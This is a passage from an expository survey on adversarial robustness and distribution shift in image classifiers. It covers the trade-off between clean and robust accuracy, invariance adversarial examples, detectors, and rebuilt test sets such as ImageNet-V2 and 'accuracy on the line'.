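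Tsipras and colleagues also looked for the same pattern in real data by training linear classifiers to tell handwritten fives from sevens. The standard classifier gave weight even to pixels barely related to the label, while the adversarially trained one gave no weight to pixels below a certain strength. Standard training on more of the weak pixels raised clean accuracy and lowered robustness. These results resemble the constructed task but do not prove that the same bound holds for images. *VanillaBench* cites the theorem as showing that the trade-off is inherent and not a result of poor training, but this is proven only for the constructed task.

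### Natural error and boundary error

A classifier can fail an adversarial test on an image in two ways. It may mislabel the original, or it may label the original correctly but mislabel some permitted altered version. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2019), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, call the shares of these failures the natural error and the boundary error:

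$$\mathcal{R}_{\text{rob}} = \mathcal{R}_{\text{nat}} + \mathcal{R}_{\text{bdy}}$$

In Hou and Liu's experiment on CIFAR-10, the standard model had a natural error of 4.9% and a boundary error of 95.1% at a perturbation limit of 8/255. The model adversarially trained at that limit had a natural error of 15.9% and a boundary error of at least 41.0%.

The equation holds for every classifier, so it alone doesn't establish a conflict between clean and robust accuracy. Zhang and colleagues show such a conflict with an example in which inputs are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and the class alternates in stripes of width $\varepsilon$. The most accurate classifier follows the stripes and has no natural error, but every input is within $\varepsilon$ of a boundary, so its robust error is 100%. A classifier that labels every input positive has a natural error of 50% and no boundary error, so its robust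 error is 50%.

In this example, a change of $\varepsilon$ can move an input into the next stripe, where its true class is different, but the robust error still counts the original label as correct. The constant classifier scores better because its prediction stays the same even when the true class changes.

Counting errors directly is too hard to optimise, so Zhang and colleagues derive a smooth upper bound on robust error. It leads to TRADES, which trains a two-class classifier by minimising

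$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\phi\big(f(x)\,y\big) + \max_{\|x'-x\|\le\varepsilon} \phi\big(f(x)\,f(x')/\lambda\big)\Big].$$

Here the sign of the score $f(x)$ gives the label, and $\phi$ is a loss that decreases as its argument grows, such as $\log_2(1+e^{-a})$. The first term is small when the clean input gets the right label. The second is small when the clean and altered inputs get scores that have the same sign and are well away from zero. This second term does not use the true label, whereas Mądry and colleagues' method penalises wrong predictions on the altered images.

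A small $\lambda$ puts more weight on keeping the output steady. In the striped example, training tends towards the constant classifier as $\lambda$ approaches zero, and towards the most accurate one as $\lambda$ grows. For networks with many classes, the second term becomes the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the softmax outputs for the clean and altered images, as Teymourian, Moslemi and colleagues (2026) describe in *SORA*. This divergence is zero when the two sets of probabilities are identical.

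### How far apart image classes lie

If every image of one class is far from every image of the others, a small change to the images can't make the classes overlap. Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues measured these distances in four data sets in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness* (2020). In the table, pixel values run from 0 to 1, and the distance between two images is their largest difference at any pixel. SVHN contains photographs of house numbers, and Restricted ImageNet groups some of ImageNet's classes into a few broad ones.

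| Data set | Closest training images of different classes | Closest test and training images of different classes | Usual attack size |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.737 | 0.812 | 0.1 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.212 | 0.220 | 0.031 |
| SVHN | 0.094 | 0.110 | 0.031 |
| Restricted ImageNet | 0.180 | 0.224 | 0.005 |

These distances exclude a handful of duplicated or extremely noisy images. In every row, the distances are more than twice the attack size, so no permitted changes could turn two images of different classes into the same image.

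Yang and colleagues then prove that an accurate and robust classifier exists whenever classes are at least $2r$ apart and the attacker can change an image by at most $r$. This classifier assigns an input to the class with the nearest member. After a change smaller than $r$, an image is still less than $r$ from its own class and more than $r$ from every other class, so its label stays correct. On CIFAR-10, the closest training images of different classes are 54 brightness steps apart, so an attack of 8 steps leaves an image at most 8 steps from its own class and at least 46 from any other.

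The proof requires knowing every image that could belong to each class, but a training set contains only a small sample of them. A new photograph of a cat may be just as far from the training photographs of cats as from those of dogs.

Yang and colleagues argue that the construction by Tsipras and colleagues does not describe image data, because its classes overlap. The weak features can take any value, and the strong feature sometimes indicates the wrong class. The objection is correct, but measuring distances in a data set would not reveal the overlap. Among 50,000 examples from that task, with 10,000 weak features, the closest two from different classes would almost certainly be more than 4 apart, which is over 60 times the attack size of 0.06. The classes would therefore look well separated, even though no classifier with 99% clean accuracy on that task can exceed 19% robust accuracy.

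The measured distances therefore guarantee that some classifier is accurate and robust on the images in the data set, but not on new images from the same source. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that their measurements don't imply perfect accuracy on the whole distribution, but they expect images of different classes to be close so rarely that test sets don't contain such pairs. As support, they cite other calculations which found that the lowest possible robust error on standard data sets is zero for typical attack sizes, but these calculations have the same limitation. *Certified Robustness from Approximate Gaussian Mixture Structures in Pretrained Latent Spaces* (2026) describes related bounds, in which the lowest possible robust error rises as the distributions of the two classes move closer together.

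Even if a classifier that is both accurate and robust exists, training may not find it. Yang and colleagues' adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network labelled 99.8% of clean training images correctly but only 83.5% of clean test images. Under attack, its accuracy was 93.5% on training images and 43.5% on test images. The network could fit the training data robustly, but most of that robustness did not carry over to new images.

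Yang and colleagues reduced this gap with dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network during training. On SVHN, it raised the clean accuracy of one TRADES network from 91.9% to 94.1% and its accuracy under attack from 54.4% to 62.4%. The gains on CIFAR-10 were much smaller, from 85.6% to 86.4% and from 46.6% to 49.0%. At least part of the conflict between clean and robust accuracy in these networks therefore came from how they were trained.

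### Too few training examples

Raghunathan, Xie and colleagues (2020) show in *Understanding and Mitigating the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Accuracy* how training on extra, correctly labelled examples can make a model worse, even when the correct answer is robust. They prove this for linear regression, which predicts a number instead of a class.

Suppose the true rule gives three inputs the weights $(1, 0, 1)$. A learner sees one example, $(0,0,1)$, with the correct value 1. Many sets of weights fit it, and the learner picks the one with the smallest sum of squares, $(0,0,1)$. If the learner also sees $(1,1,0)$ with its correct value, 1, it picks $(0.5, 0.5, 1)$. The second example moves the first weight closer to its true value of 1 but moves the second weight away from its true value of 0.

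The error in the second input's weight matters more if that input varies much more than the first. If the inputs are uncorrelated, with mean zero and variances of 1 and 10, the mean squared error rises from 1 to $0.25 \times 1 + 0.25 \times 10 = 2.75$. A third example, such as $(1,-1,0)$, would determine all three weights and remove the error. The error increases because there are too few examples and the preference for small weights does not suit the data.

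Adversarial training also adds correctly labelled examples close to the existing ones. If this explanation carries over to neural networks, the loss of clean accuracy should shrink as the training set grows, and Raghunathan and colleagues found that it did on CIFAR-10. Tsipras and colleagues had reported almost the opposite, that adversarial training sometimes improved clean accuracy when there were few training images, especially on MNIST, and fell behind standard training only when there were more.

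The two findings may come from different parts of the same curve. Raghunathan and colleagues describe a proof by Min and colleagues (2020) that, in a simple model with weak attacks, the gap first grows with more data and then shrinks to zero. With attacks strong enough to change the true answer, the gap remains even with infinite data. The image experiments used different networks and attacks, so they can't confirm that the gap follows this curve.

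Labelling more images is expensive, but unlabelled ones may be enough. In robust self-training, a standard model learns from the labelled images and labels the unlabelled ones, and a second model trains adversarially on both sets. An earlier paper, *Adversarial Training Can Hurt Generalization* (2019), uses an example to explain why this can work. In the example, a standard model needs only a few labels to fit the overall pattern, so its labels for other points are good enough to stop the robust model from departing from that pattern.

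Raghunathan and colleagues prove that this procedure removes the conflict between clean and robust accuracy for linear regression with noiseless labels and unlimited unlabelled data. The second model's clean error is no higher than the first's, and its robust error equals its clean error. They also tested the procedure on CIFAR-10 with 500,000 unlabelled images, using a 20-step attack with perturbations limited to 8/255. The table gives accuracy in percent.

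| Training | Unlabelled images | Clean | Under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | No | 95.2 | 0.8 |
| Adversarial | No | 87.3 | 45.8 |
| TRADES | No | 84.0 | 55.4 |
| Standard self-training | Yes | 96.4 | 0.3 |
| Robust self-training, adversarial | Yes | 91.8 | 58.5 |
| Robust self-training, TRADES | Yes | 89.7 | 63.1 |

Unlabelled images raised clean and robust accuracy for both robust methods. They also helped the standard model, so the fairest comparison is between models trained on the same images. In that comparison, ordinary adversarial training lost 7.9 points of clean accuracy without the unlabelled images and 4.6 points with them. Limited data therefore seems to explain a substantial part of the loss. The experiment doesn't show whether more images would remove the rest.

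The effect of robust training on clean accuracy also depends on how the attacker can change the images. When the attacker could only rotate and shift them, robust training raised clean accuracy from 94.6% to 95.0%, and robust self-training raised it to 95.8%.

### How these results fit together

The proofs are all compatible because they make different assumptions about the data.

| Result | Assumption | Consequence |
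|---|---|---|
| Tsipras and colleagues | An attacker can reverse the weak features, and the strong feature is sometimes wrong | The conflict remains with unlimited data |
| Zhang and colleagues' stripes | A permitted change can alter the true class | The conflict remains with unlimited data |
| Yang and colleagues | Classes are at least twice the attack size apart | An accurate and robust classifier exists |
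| Raghunathan and colleagues | The correct answer is robust, but training examples are scarce | The conflict can disappear with enough data |

Limited data can explain a lack of robustness even on tasks where a perfectly robust classifier exists. *Sample Complexity of Adversarially Robust Linear Classification on Separated Data* (2020) studies tasks in which some linear classifier makes no errors even under attack. For a family of such tasks, the number of examples needed to learn an accurate classifier does not depend on the number of features, but the number needed to learn a robust one may increase with the number of features.

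For images, the main evidence that a classifier can be both accurate and robust is human vision. Raghunathan and colleagues point out that people classify images accurately and don't notice the perturbations usually studied. But Tsipras and colleagues note that networks are more accurate than people on some benchmarks, possibly because they use fragile features that people ignore. On those benchmarks, human vision shows that a robust classifier can be as accurate as people, but not that it can be as accurate as the best standard network.

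Even when clean and robust accuracy unavoidably conflict, the conflict can be small. Suppose two features have means of 1 and 0.2 for one class and −1 and −0.2 for the other, with a variance of 1. The most accurate linear classifier uses both features and scores 84.6% on clean inputs, but 78.4% if an attacker can change each feature by up to 0.2. The most robust linear classifier ignores the second feature and scores 84.1% on clean inputs and 78.8% under attack. More data can't remove these differences of about half a percentage point.

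*Adversarially Trained Linear Transformers Are Optimal Robust In-Context Learners for Gaussian Mixtures* (2026) studies simplified transformers that learn a task from examples in their input. With unlimited data, adversarial training lowers their clean accuracy by a fixed amount in some tasks with normally distributed classes but does not lower it in others.

*On the tradeoff between robustness and geometric accuracy in adversarial training* (2026) proves a limit on how far robustness can move a flexible classifier's decision region from that of the most accurate classifier. Under its assumptions, the distance is at most proportional to $\sqrt{\varepsilon}$, and the limit is tighter if the most accurate classifier's boundary has additional structure. However, a small shift of the boundary can reduce clean accuracy by a little or a lot, depending on how many inputs lie near it.

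*Geometrically Constrained Learning I* (2026) gives an algorithm for learning classifiers that have few inputs near their boundary. The learned classifier's error is close to the lowest possible among such classifiers, given conditions on their boundaries at every scale. That error is still high when every classifier of this kind is inaccurate, as in the striped example.

The training method may also contribute. In *Robust Alignment*, Wang, Ye and colleagues (2026) identified CIFAR-10 training images that an attacker could make the classifier mislabel with a tenth of the usual change. Using smaller changes on these images during adversarial training improved clean accuracy and hardly affected robustness, whereas doing so on the other images greatly reduced robustness. Standard adversarial training therefore seems to sacrifice some clean accuracy for little gain in robustness. They also proved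 that unlabelled data can close the gap in a simple model with normally distributed classes, which agrees with the earlier work on self-training.

None of this determines how much of the accuracy loss on photographs is unavoidable. Some of it is probably avoidable, given the gains from unlabelled images, dropout and gentler treatment of difficult images. But researchers have not eliminated it in practice, and Wang, Ding and Wang (2026) describe it as persistent in *Sparse Fine-Tuning for Parameter-Efficient Adversarial Training*.

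### When a robust classifier ignores a real change of class

An adversarial test assumes that no permitted change alters the true class. In *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020) tested this assumption on MNIST by looking for small changes that make people see a different digit while the network keeps its original answer. They call the resulting images invariance adversarial examples because the network is too insensitive to the change.

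To make them automatically, they took a test digit and searched for the closest training digit of another class, allowing small rotations and shifts. They then moved the test digit towards it as far as the limit allowed. They also altered 50 digits by hand in an image editor. Forty people labelled samples of the results, mixed with unaltered digits. A change counted as successful if at least 70% of the answers agreed on a new label.

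| Largest change per pixel | Successful, automatic | Successful, by hand |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 21% | 26% |
| 0.4 | 37% | 88% |

One network was certified to be 87% accurate under every change up to 0.4. On the 100 automatically generated examples at that limit, the network gave the original label 96% of the time but matched people's labels only 63% of the time. On the examples made by hand, it matched people's labels 12% of the time. The certificate is mathematically correct, but it guarantees the original label even after the digit has changed.

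Standard networks did better on this test. At a limit of 0.3, a standard ResNet-18 agreed with people on 33% of the successful examples, while an adversarially trained network agreed on none. There were only 21 such examples, but the pattern was the same at 0.4, and networks trained against larger changes agreed with people less often.

These results also limit what we can conclude from the distances between classes. The closest MNIST training digits of different classes are 0.737 apart, so the existence proof covers changes of up to about 0.37. But people already saw a different digit in a fifth of the automatically generated examples at 0.3. An image can look like a five and still be far from every five in the data set, and a classifier that keeps labelling it a three counts as robust. Yang and colleagues used a much smaller limit of 0.1.

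Tramèr and colleagues suggest that MNIST doesn't penalise this behaviour because its digits are centred and straightened, so crude features, such as the number of bright pixels, can predict the class better than they would in ordinary handwriting. Training on rotated and shifted digits made the networks agree with people more often, but those trained against large changes still agreed less often than a standard network.

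The underlying difficulty is that pixel distance does not match what people see. In one ImageNet photograph, Tramèr and colleagues replaced a goldfinch with a pineapple, using an $\ell_2$ change of length 19. Random noise of the same length left the bird easy to recognise. A classifier robust to every change of that length would therefore miss the pineapple. A distance measure that always agreed with people would solve this problem, but Tramèr and colleagues prove that constructing one is as hard as solving the classification task, because anyone who had such a measure could label each new image by finding its nearest labelled example.

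A test should therefore limit changes to a size that preserves the class. For CIFAR-10, Tramèr and colleagues cite work in which changes of 25/255, about three times the usual limit of 8/255, reliably fooled people. Defences that aim for robustness at 32/255 may be too insensitive. High robust accuracy at such limits can be a fault, because the test counts a prediction as wrong when it correctly reflects a change in the object.

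### From detecting attacks to classifying them correctly

Many limits on classifiers also apply to detectors, which reject suspicious inputs, because Tramèr proved that a detector robust at $\varepsilon$ can be turned into a slow classifier robust at $\varepsilon/2$. For example, one published detector claimed 75% robustness on CIFAR-10 to $\ell_2$ changes of 2.9. This implies a classifier with 75% robust accuracy at 1.45, where the best known result was 30%.

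Conversely, a classifier that is robust to changes up to $\varepsilon/2$ can be turned into a detector for changes up to $\varepsilon$. The detector rejects any input within $\varepsilon/2$ of another input that the classifier labels differently. If an attacker changes an image by at most $\varepsilon$, the point halfway between the original and the altered image is within $\varepsilon/2$ of both. The classifier labels that point correctly, so if it mislabels the altered image, the two labels differ and the detector rejects that image. The detector also rejects clean images on which the classifier isn't robust, so its clean accuracy can fall to the classifier's robust accuracy.

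Certified defences match this relationship closely. On CIFAR-10, one classifier had a certified robust accuracy of 39% at a perturbation limit of 4/255, and a separate detector had 37% at 8/255. When both limits were doubled, the classifier had 33% and the detector had 32%.

The classifier obtained from a detector is too slow to use. If unlimited computation could make classifiers much more robust, a very good detector would therefore be consistent with the poor results of practical classifiers. Tramèr doubts that computation would help this much. Adversarial training can already reach 100% robust accuracy on the CIFAR-10 training images, which suggests that data is the main constraint. The slow classifier needs no more training data than the detector, so an implausibly robust detector would have overcome the shortage of data that seems to limit classifiers' robustness.

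The conflict between clean and robust accuracy also applies to detectors. Tramèr applies the bound from Tsipras and colleagues to them, but the paper gives the attack size as $\varepsilon/2$ where the reduction supports $2\varepsilon$. For this particular task, the original proof gives a stronger result, because it depends only on how often a classifier gives the label that the weak features suggest, and a detector that rejects an input doesn't give that label. With $p = 0.95$, a detector that accepts and correctly labels 99% of clean inputs can reject or correctly label at most 19% of attacked ones, at the same attack size as before.

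The general reduction works only for distances that satisfy the triangle inequality. Adversarial patches are usually measured by the area they cover, which does not satisfy it, so a patch detector might still be much easier to build than a classifier that resists patches.

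## Newly collected test data

Researchers can also test a classifier on real photographs collected separately from its training set. These photographs vary naturally, so nobody has to simulate the variation. But whoever builds the test set still chooses which photographs to keep, and these choices can change a classifier's accuracy by more than ten percentage points.

### Rebuilding CIFAR-10 and ImageNet

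By the late 2010s, developers had tuned networks on the same CIFAR-10 and ImageNet test images for almost a decade, so the best scores might have reflected choices that happened to suit those images. In *Do CIFAR-10 Classifiers Generalize to CIFAR-10?* (2018), Recht, Roelofs and colleagues collected new test images for CIFAR-10 and found that accuracy fell by 4 to 10 points on them. Their 2019 study, *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, tested more models and added ImageNet.

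For both CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, the researchers repeated the original collection process as closely as they could. They drew new candidates for CIFAR-10 from Tiny Images, the larger collection it came from, and two of them took the place of the original student labellers. The resulting set, CIFAR-10.1, has 2,000 images. For ImageNet, they took photographs from Flickr that were uploaded in a similar period to the originals. Paid online workers looked at grids of 48 images and selected the ones that showed a given class. ImageNet-V2 has 10,000 of these photographs, ten per class.

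The table gives accuracy in percent for some of the models. The last row in each group is a method that predates convolutional networks.

| Data set | Model | Original test set | New test set | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | PyramidNet with AutoAugment | 98.4 | 95.5 | 2.9 |
| CIFAR-10 | WideResNet-28-10 | 95.9 | 89.7 | 6.2 |
| CIFAR-10 | VGG-15 | 93.0 | 84.9 | 8.1 |
| CIFAR-10 | Random features | 85.6 | 73.1 | 12.5 |
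| ImageNet | PNASNet | 82.9 | 72.2 | 10.7 |
| ImageNet | ResNet-152 | 78.3 | 67.0 | 11.3 |
| ImageNet | AlexNet | 56.5 | 44.0 | 12.5 |
| ImageNet | Fisher vectors | 35.1 | 24.1 | 11.0 |

Every model lost accuracy, by 3 to 15 points on CIFAR-10 and mostly by 11 to 14 on ImageNet. These drops are too large to be due to chance, because with 10,000 images the 95% confidence interval is at most about 1 point either way.

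Overfitting to the old test images is also an unlikely explanation. If years of tuning had improved accuracy only on those images, later models should have gained little on the new ones. Instead, Recht and colleagues found that the new accuracy was about $1.69a - 72.7$ on CIFAR-10 and $1.11a - 20.2$ on ImageNet, where $a$ is the original accuracy in percent. Each extra point on the old test set came with more than one extra point on the new one. The rankings also hardly changed. ResNet-152, for example, ranked 21st on both ImageNet test sets. These results can't rule out a form of overfitting that lowered every model's new accuracy by the same number of points, but Recht and colleagues considered it more likely that the new images were slightly harder.

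They also tested one adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network. Its accuracy lay almost exactly on the line for the other models, so its training gave no extra protection against this change in the data.

### How much of the drop came from selection

An image's selection frequency is the share of workers who select it as showing its class. Recht and colleagues used different rules to build three versions of the new ImageNet test set from the same candidate images.

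| Rule for choosing images | Average selection frequency | Average change in accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Match the frequencies of the original images | 0.73 | −11.8 points |
| Take images with a frequency of at least 0.7 | 0.85 | −3.2 points |
| Take the ten highest in each class | 0.93 | +2.1 points |

The name ImageNet-V2 usually refers to the first version. The original images had an average frequency of 0.71, so the new ones should have been at least as easy to recognise.

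*Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication* (Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues, 2020) explains why matching ImageNet and its replication on measured selection frequency did not match them on true selection frequency. Each measurement came from only about ten workers, so it was noisy. The original ImageNet images had already been filtered, whereas the Flickr candidates included many doubtful ones. A candidate's score of 0.75 was therefore more likely to be too high than the same score for an ImageNet image.

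They illustrate the size of this effect with a simple model in which the true frequencies follow beta distributions with parameters $(\alpha+1, \beta)$ for ImageNet and $(\alpha, \beta)$ for the candidates. If $n$ workers judge each image, the matched set has the distribution

$$\frac{n}{n+\alpha+\beta}\,p_{\text{ImageNet}} + \frac{\alpha+\beta}{n+\alpha+\beta}\,p_{\text{candidates}}.$$

With $\alpha=\beta=2$ and ten workers, the new set is a mixture of 71% images with the intended distribution and 29% that resemble unfiltered candidates.

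Engstrom and colleagues then showed each real image to 40 workers. The average selection frequency was 85.2% for the original images and 80.7% for ImageNet-V2, so the new images were harder to recognise after all. Reweighting ImageNet-V2 to match these new measurements reduced the average accuracy drop from 11.7 points to 5.7. Correcting for the noise that remained even with 40 workers reduced it to 4.6 points with one statistical method and 3.6 with another. The 3.6-point estimate has a margin of error of 1.5 points and depends on a fitted model of the true frequencies. In all three estimates, selection accounts for at least half of the drop.

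This supports the view that the new images were harder and explains how that happened. The networks still have the weakness that the test exposed, since they lost about 12 points on a slightly harder selection of ordinary photographs. *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (Taori, Dave and colleagues, 2020) cites an experiment in which people were about equally accurate on both sets.

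Anzaku, Mousavi and colleagues (2024) propose a different explanation in *The Impact of the Single-Label Assumption in Image Recognition Benchmarking*. A photograph may show both a keyboard and a mouse, but the standard test accepts only one label. In their tests of 315 models, accuracy fell by about 6 to 14 points under the original labels. When they accepted any valid label, it fell by 0 to 11 points, and 78 models lost less than 1 point.

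However, the extra labels for ImageNet and ImageNet-V2 came from different projects. About 16% of the relabelled ImageNet images had several valid labels. For ImageNet-V2, *Leveraging Human-Machine Interactions for Computer Vision Dataset Quality Enhancement* (2024) reports 48%, with two labels for 23.85% of images and more than two for 24.03%. Shankar and colleagues had earlier checked 1,000 images from each set and found 30.0% for ImageNet and 34.4% for ImageNet-V2. If the people who relabelled ImageNet-V2 were more generous, accepting their labels would narrow the accuracy gap artificially. Images with several objects may also have lower selection frequencies, so the two explanations probably overlap and their estimates can't simply be added together.

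### Other ways to collect a test set

Other test sets differ from ImageNet on purpose. The table lists the best-known ones. The sizes of the first three come from *Vision Transformer Neural Architecture Search for Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (Ho, Vo and colleagues, 2025).

| Test set | How its images were chosen | Size |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-A | Photographs that ResNet-50 networks misclassified | 7,500 images, 200 classes |
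| ImageNet-R | Drawings, paintings and other renditions of objects | 30,000 images, 200 classes |
| ImageNet-Sketch | Mainly sketches and other drawings | 50,000 images, 1,000 classes |
| ObjectNet | Photographs of household objects in prescribed positions, viewpoints and rooms | – |
| WILDS | Data from new hospitals, camera locations, regions or years | Several data sets |

ImageNet-R and ImageNet-Sketch test whether a network still recognises an object when its style changes. ObjectNet shows objects outside their usual surroundings, such as a chair lying on its side in a bedroom. Borji found possible labelling problems in ObjectNet, but Taori and colleagues note that accuracy still fell substantially after accounting for them.

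WILDS tests classifiers under conditions closest to ordinary use. Its Camelyon17 data set tests them on tissue slides from a hospital that supplied no training images. iWildCam uses animal photographs taken by automatic cameras in places absent from training, and FMoW uses satellite images taken in later years than the training images. Developers can't prepare for just one simple change, because equipment, lighting and local conditions all vary together.

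ImageNet-A contains only images that ResNet-50 misclassified, so ResNet-50 scores close to zero on it. A network that makes different mistakes will score higher even if it is no better on photographs in general.

Selecting images that networks misclassify can also fill a test set with wrong labels, since a correct answer to a mislabelled image counts as an error. Guo (2026), in *Hard or Mislabeled?*, measured this on ImageNet. According to one of the dataset's two human relabellings, 11.1% of the original labels were wrong. The share was 28% among images that one ResNet-50 misclassified, and 61% among the 1,892 images that all 66 tested networks misclassified. That last group contained about a fifth of all the mislabelled images, but fewer than 2% of the correctly labelled ones.

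ImageNet-A seems to have avoided the problem, probably because people checked its images after the filtering and kept clear pictures of single objects. Guo estimates that 10% of its labels are wrong (confidence interval 5 to 16%), which is no worse than in ImageNet. In ImageNet-Hard, a similar test set built from CLIP's failures, 32% of the images taken from ImageNet have no correct label.

### Accuracy on the line

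The models kept their rankings on the rebuilt test sets partly because their new accuracies closely followed their old ones. In *Accuracy on the Line*, Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) found the same strong relationship on variants of CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, on satellite images and on wildlife photographs. It held across different architectures, training set sizes and lengths of training.

The relationship is closest to a straight line on the probit scale, which replaces an accuracy $\alpha$ with $\Phi^{-1}(\alpha)$, where $\Phi$ is again the standard normal distribution function. An accuracy of 50% becomes 0, 84% becomes about 1 and 98% about 2. The scale spreads out accuracies near 0% and 100%, where there is little room for further change. The line is

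$$\Phi^{-1}(\alpha_{\text{new}}) = u\,\Phi^{-1}(\alpha_{\text{clean}}) + v.$$

For example, consider the line through AlexNet and PNASNet in the table above. Their clean accuracies become 0.164 and 0.950, and their ImageNet-V2 accuracies become −0.151 and 0.589, which gives $u = 0.941$ and $v = -0.305$. ResNet-152 has a clean accuracy of 78.3%, or 0.782 on this scale. The line predicts an ImageNet-V2 accuracy of $0.941 \times 0.782 - 0.305 = 0.431$, which converts back to 66.7%. The measured accuracy is 67.0%.

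The probit scale matters most for weak models. For Fisher vectors, the line on the probit scale predicts an accuracy of 25.3%, while the published line on the ordinary scale, $1.11a - 20.2$, predicts 18.8%. The measured accuracy is 24.1%.

Recht and colleagues offer a simple model that would produce such a line. Suppose model $j$ has skill $s_j$, an image has difficulty $\tau$, and the chance of a right label is $\Phi(s_j - \tau)$. If difficulty is normally distributed with mean $\mu$ and variance $\sigma^2$, the model's accuracy is

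$$\alpha_j = \Phi\left(\frac{s_j-\mu}{\sqrt{\sigma^2+1}}\right).$$

On the probit scale, this is a linear function of skill for any test set, so the accuracies on two test sets are linear functions of each other. If the new images are harder on average but equally varied, the slope is 1 and every model's probit accuracy falls by the same amount. With $u = 1$ and $v = -0.35$, a model with 56.5% clean accuracy loses 13.9 points and one with 82.9% loses 10.3. The better model loses fewer points even though the change in difficulty is the same for both, so a smaller loss is weak evidence that a model is more robust to the shift itself.

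Effective robustness corrects for this by comparing each model with the line. If $\beta$ is the line's prediction from clean accuracy, the effective robustness of a classifier $f$ is

$$\rho(f) = \alpha_{\text{new}}(f) - \beta\big(\alpha_{\text{clean}}(f)\big).$$

In the example, ResNet-152 has an effective robustness of only 0.3 points. A network with the same clean accuracy but 73% accuracy on ImageNet-V2 would have 6.3 points.

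Some papers use a ratio instead. *A Meta-Analysis of Distributionally Robust Models* (Feuer, Joshi and Hegde, 2022) measures the share of a model's ImageNet accuracy that it keeps on other test sets. This ratio can differ between models with the same effective robustness. AlexNet keeps 78% of its accuracy on ImageNet-V2 and PNASNet keeps 87%, but both lie on the example line, so both have an effective robustness of zero. PNASNet's higher ratio partly reflects its higher clean accuracy.

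The linear relationship between clean and shifted accuracy does not hold for every shift. Miller and colleagues found that it was weaker for the tissue slides in Camelyon17 and for some synthetic corruptions. *OODRobustBench* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2023) reproduces figures from that study showing that clean accuracy explained 99% of the variation in accuracy on CIFAR-10.1 but almost none under Gaussian noise. When the relationship is linear, *Agreement-on-the-Line* (2022) uses agreement between models to estimate shifted accuracy without labels.

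### When clean accuracy points the wrong way

The line does not have to slope upwards. Suppose that 95% of the phones in the training photographs lie on desks and 95% of the radios stand on shelves, while in new photographs the proportions are reversed. A classifier that relies only on the background scores 95% on clean test data and 5% on the new photographs. One that relies on the object's shape might score 90% on both. Choosing the classifier with the higher clean accuracy would be a serious mistake.

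Teney, Oh and colleagues (2022), in *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets*, found such reversals in real data. They took ten networks trained on Camelyon17 and retrained only the last layer of each for one to ten passes through the data. For nearly every network, the versions with higher accuracy on familiar data had lower accuracy on shifted data, although the differences were often small.

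Teney and colleagues then trained sets of 24 last layers together, with a penalty for relying on the same features. These classifiers covered a much wider range of accuracies. As accuracy on familiar data increased, accuracy on shifted data first rose and then fell, so the best classifier for shifted data was not the most accurate on familiar data. They also found inverse relationships of varying degrees in four of five other data sets.

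Earlier studies could easily have missed this pattern. When Teney and colleagues kept only the versions trained for ten passes over the training data and plotted all ten networks together, the points formed a vertical line because clean accuracy was similar while accuracy under shift varied widely. Many benchmarks recommend choosing models by clean accuracy, which discards the models that would reveal a trade-off. As Teney and colleagues acknowledge, it remains unclear how often such trade-offs occur in practice.

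Wrong labels in the training data can have a similar effect. A classifier can often fit a wrong label only by using an irrelevant detail of the image, and relying on that detail may do little harm until the data changes. Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2024) found in *Accuracy on the wrong line* that noisy data combined with irrelevant features can be enough to make the correlation between accuracy on the original distribution and accuracy under shift negative. They also proved a lower bound on the error under shift for linear classifiers.

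Two more recent papers question what can be concluded from the upward line. In *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?*, Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025) note that ordinary training often beats methods designed to avoid misleading features such as backgrounds. They argue that many benchmarks can't test the main purpose of these methods because they don't include shifts in which those features become harmful. An upward line on such a benchmark still helps predict accuracy under similar shifts, but the trend may not hold under a shift that swaps the classes' usual backgrounds.

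The second paper, *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, examines how average accuracy can hide failures on part of a shifted test set. Suppose one model scores 60% on each half of the set, while a model with higher clean accuracy scores 55% on one half and 80% on the other. The second model has the higher average, 67.5% to 60%, but does worse on half of the images. Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) searched standard benchmarks for groups of images in which higher clean accuracy predicted lower accuracy under shift. They found such groups, sometimes containing more than half of the test set. This kind of search can pick up accidental patterns, but they report that the images within a group are also related in meaning, which makes chance a less likely explanation.

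Even when accuracy under shift rises with clean accuracy, the trend can be of little help in choosing between similar models. Ho and colleagues tested 3,000 vision transformers on eight altered or newly collected versions of ImageNet. In groups of architectures whose clean accuracies spanned 1.39 points on average, accuracies under shift spanned 3.80 points on average and up to 11.85. Recht and colleagues' models ranged from 21% to 83% on ImageNet, so their line could fit very well overall and still be of little use for comparing two networks that differ by half a point.

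### Training data that already covers the shift

The models furthest above the line are trained on web images and their captions. In a comparison by Feuer and colleagues, a large CLIP model had 75.5% accuracy on ImageNet and kept an average of 93.8% of that accuracy on test sets with natural changes. ResNet-34 had a similar ImageNet accuracy, 73.3%, but kept only 42.3% of it. Only three models kept more than 90%, and all three were trained on at least 400 million captioned images.

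Overlap between the training and test data could explain part of this lead. ImageNet-V2 came from public Flickr pages that a web crawl could also reach, so the training collection may contain the test images. Suppose a model labels 60% of unfamiliar test images correctly but has memorised the right labels for a tenth of the test set. Its measured accuracy is $0.9 \times 60 + 10 = 64\%$. If the standard test set has no overlap, the model's effective robustness rises by 4 points without any improvement on new images.

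The training collection may also contain other images similar to the test images. ImageNet-Sketch is a distribution shift for a network trained on ImageNet's photographs, but a much smaller one for a model that has seen millions of drawings. The line is based mostly on networks trained on ImageNet, so a web-trained model's height above it reflects both the benefit of broader data and any improvement in how the model learns. Teney and colleagues cite a study by Fang and colleagues, which found that CLIP's robustness depends on the distribution of its training data, not the quantity.

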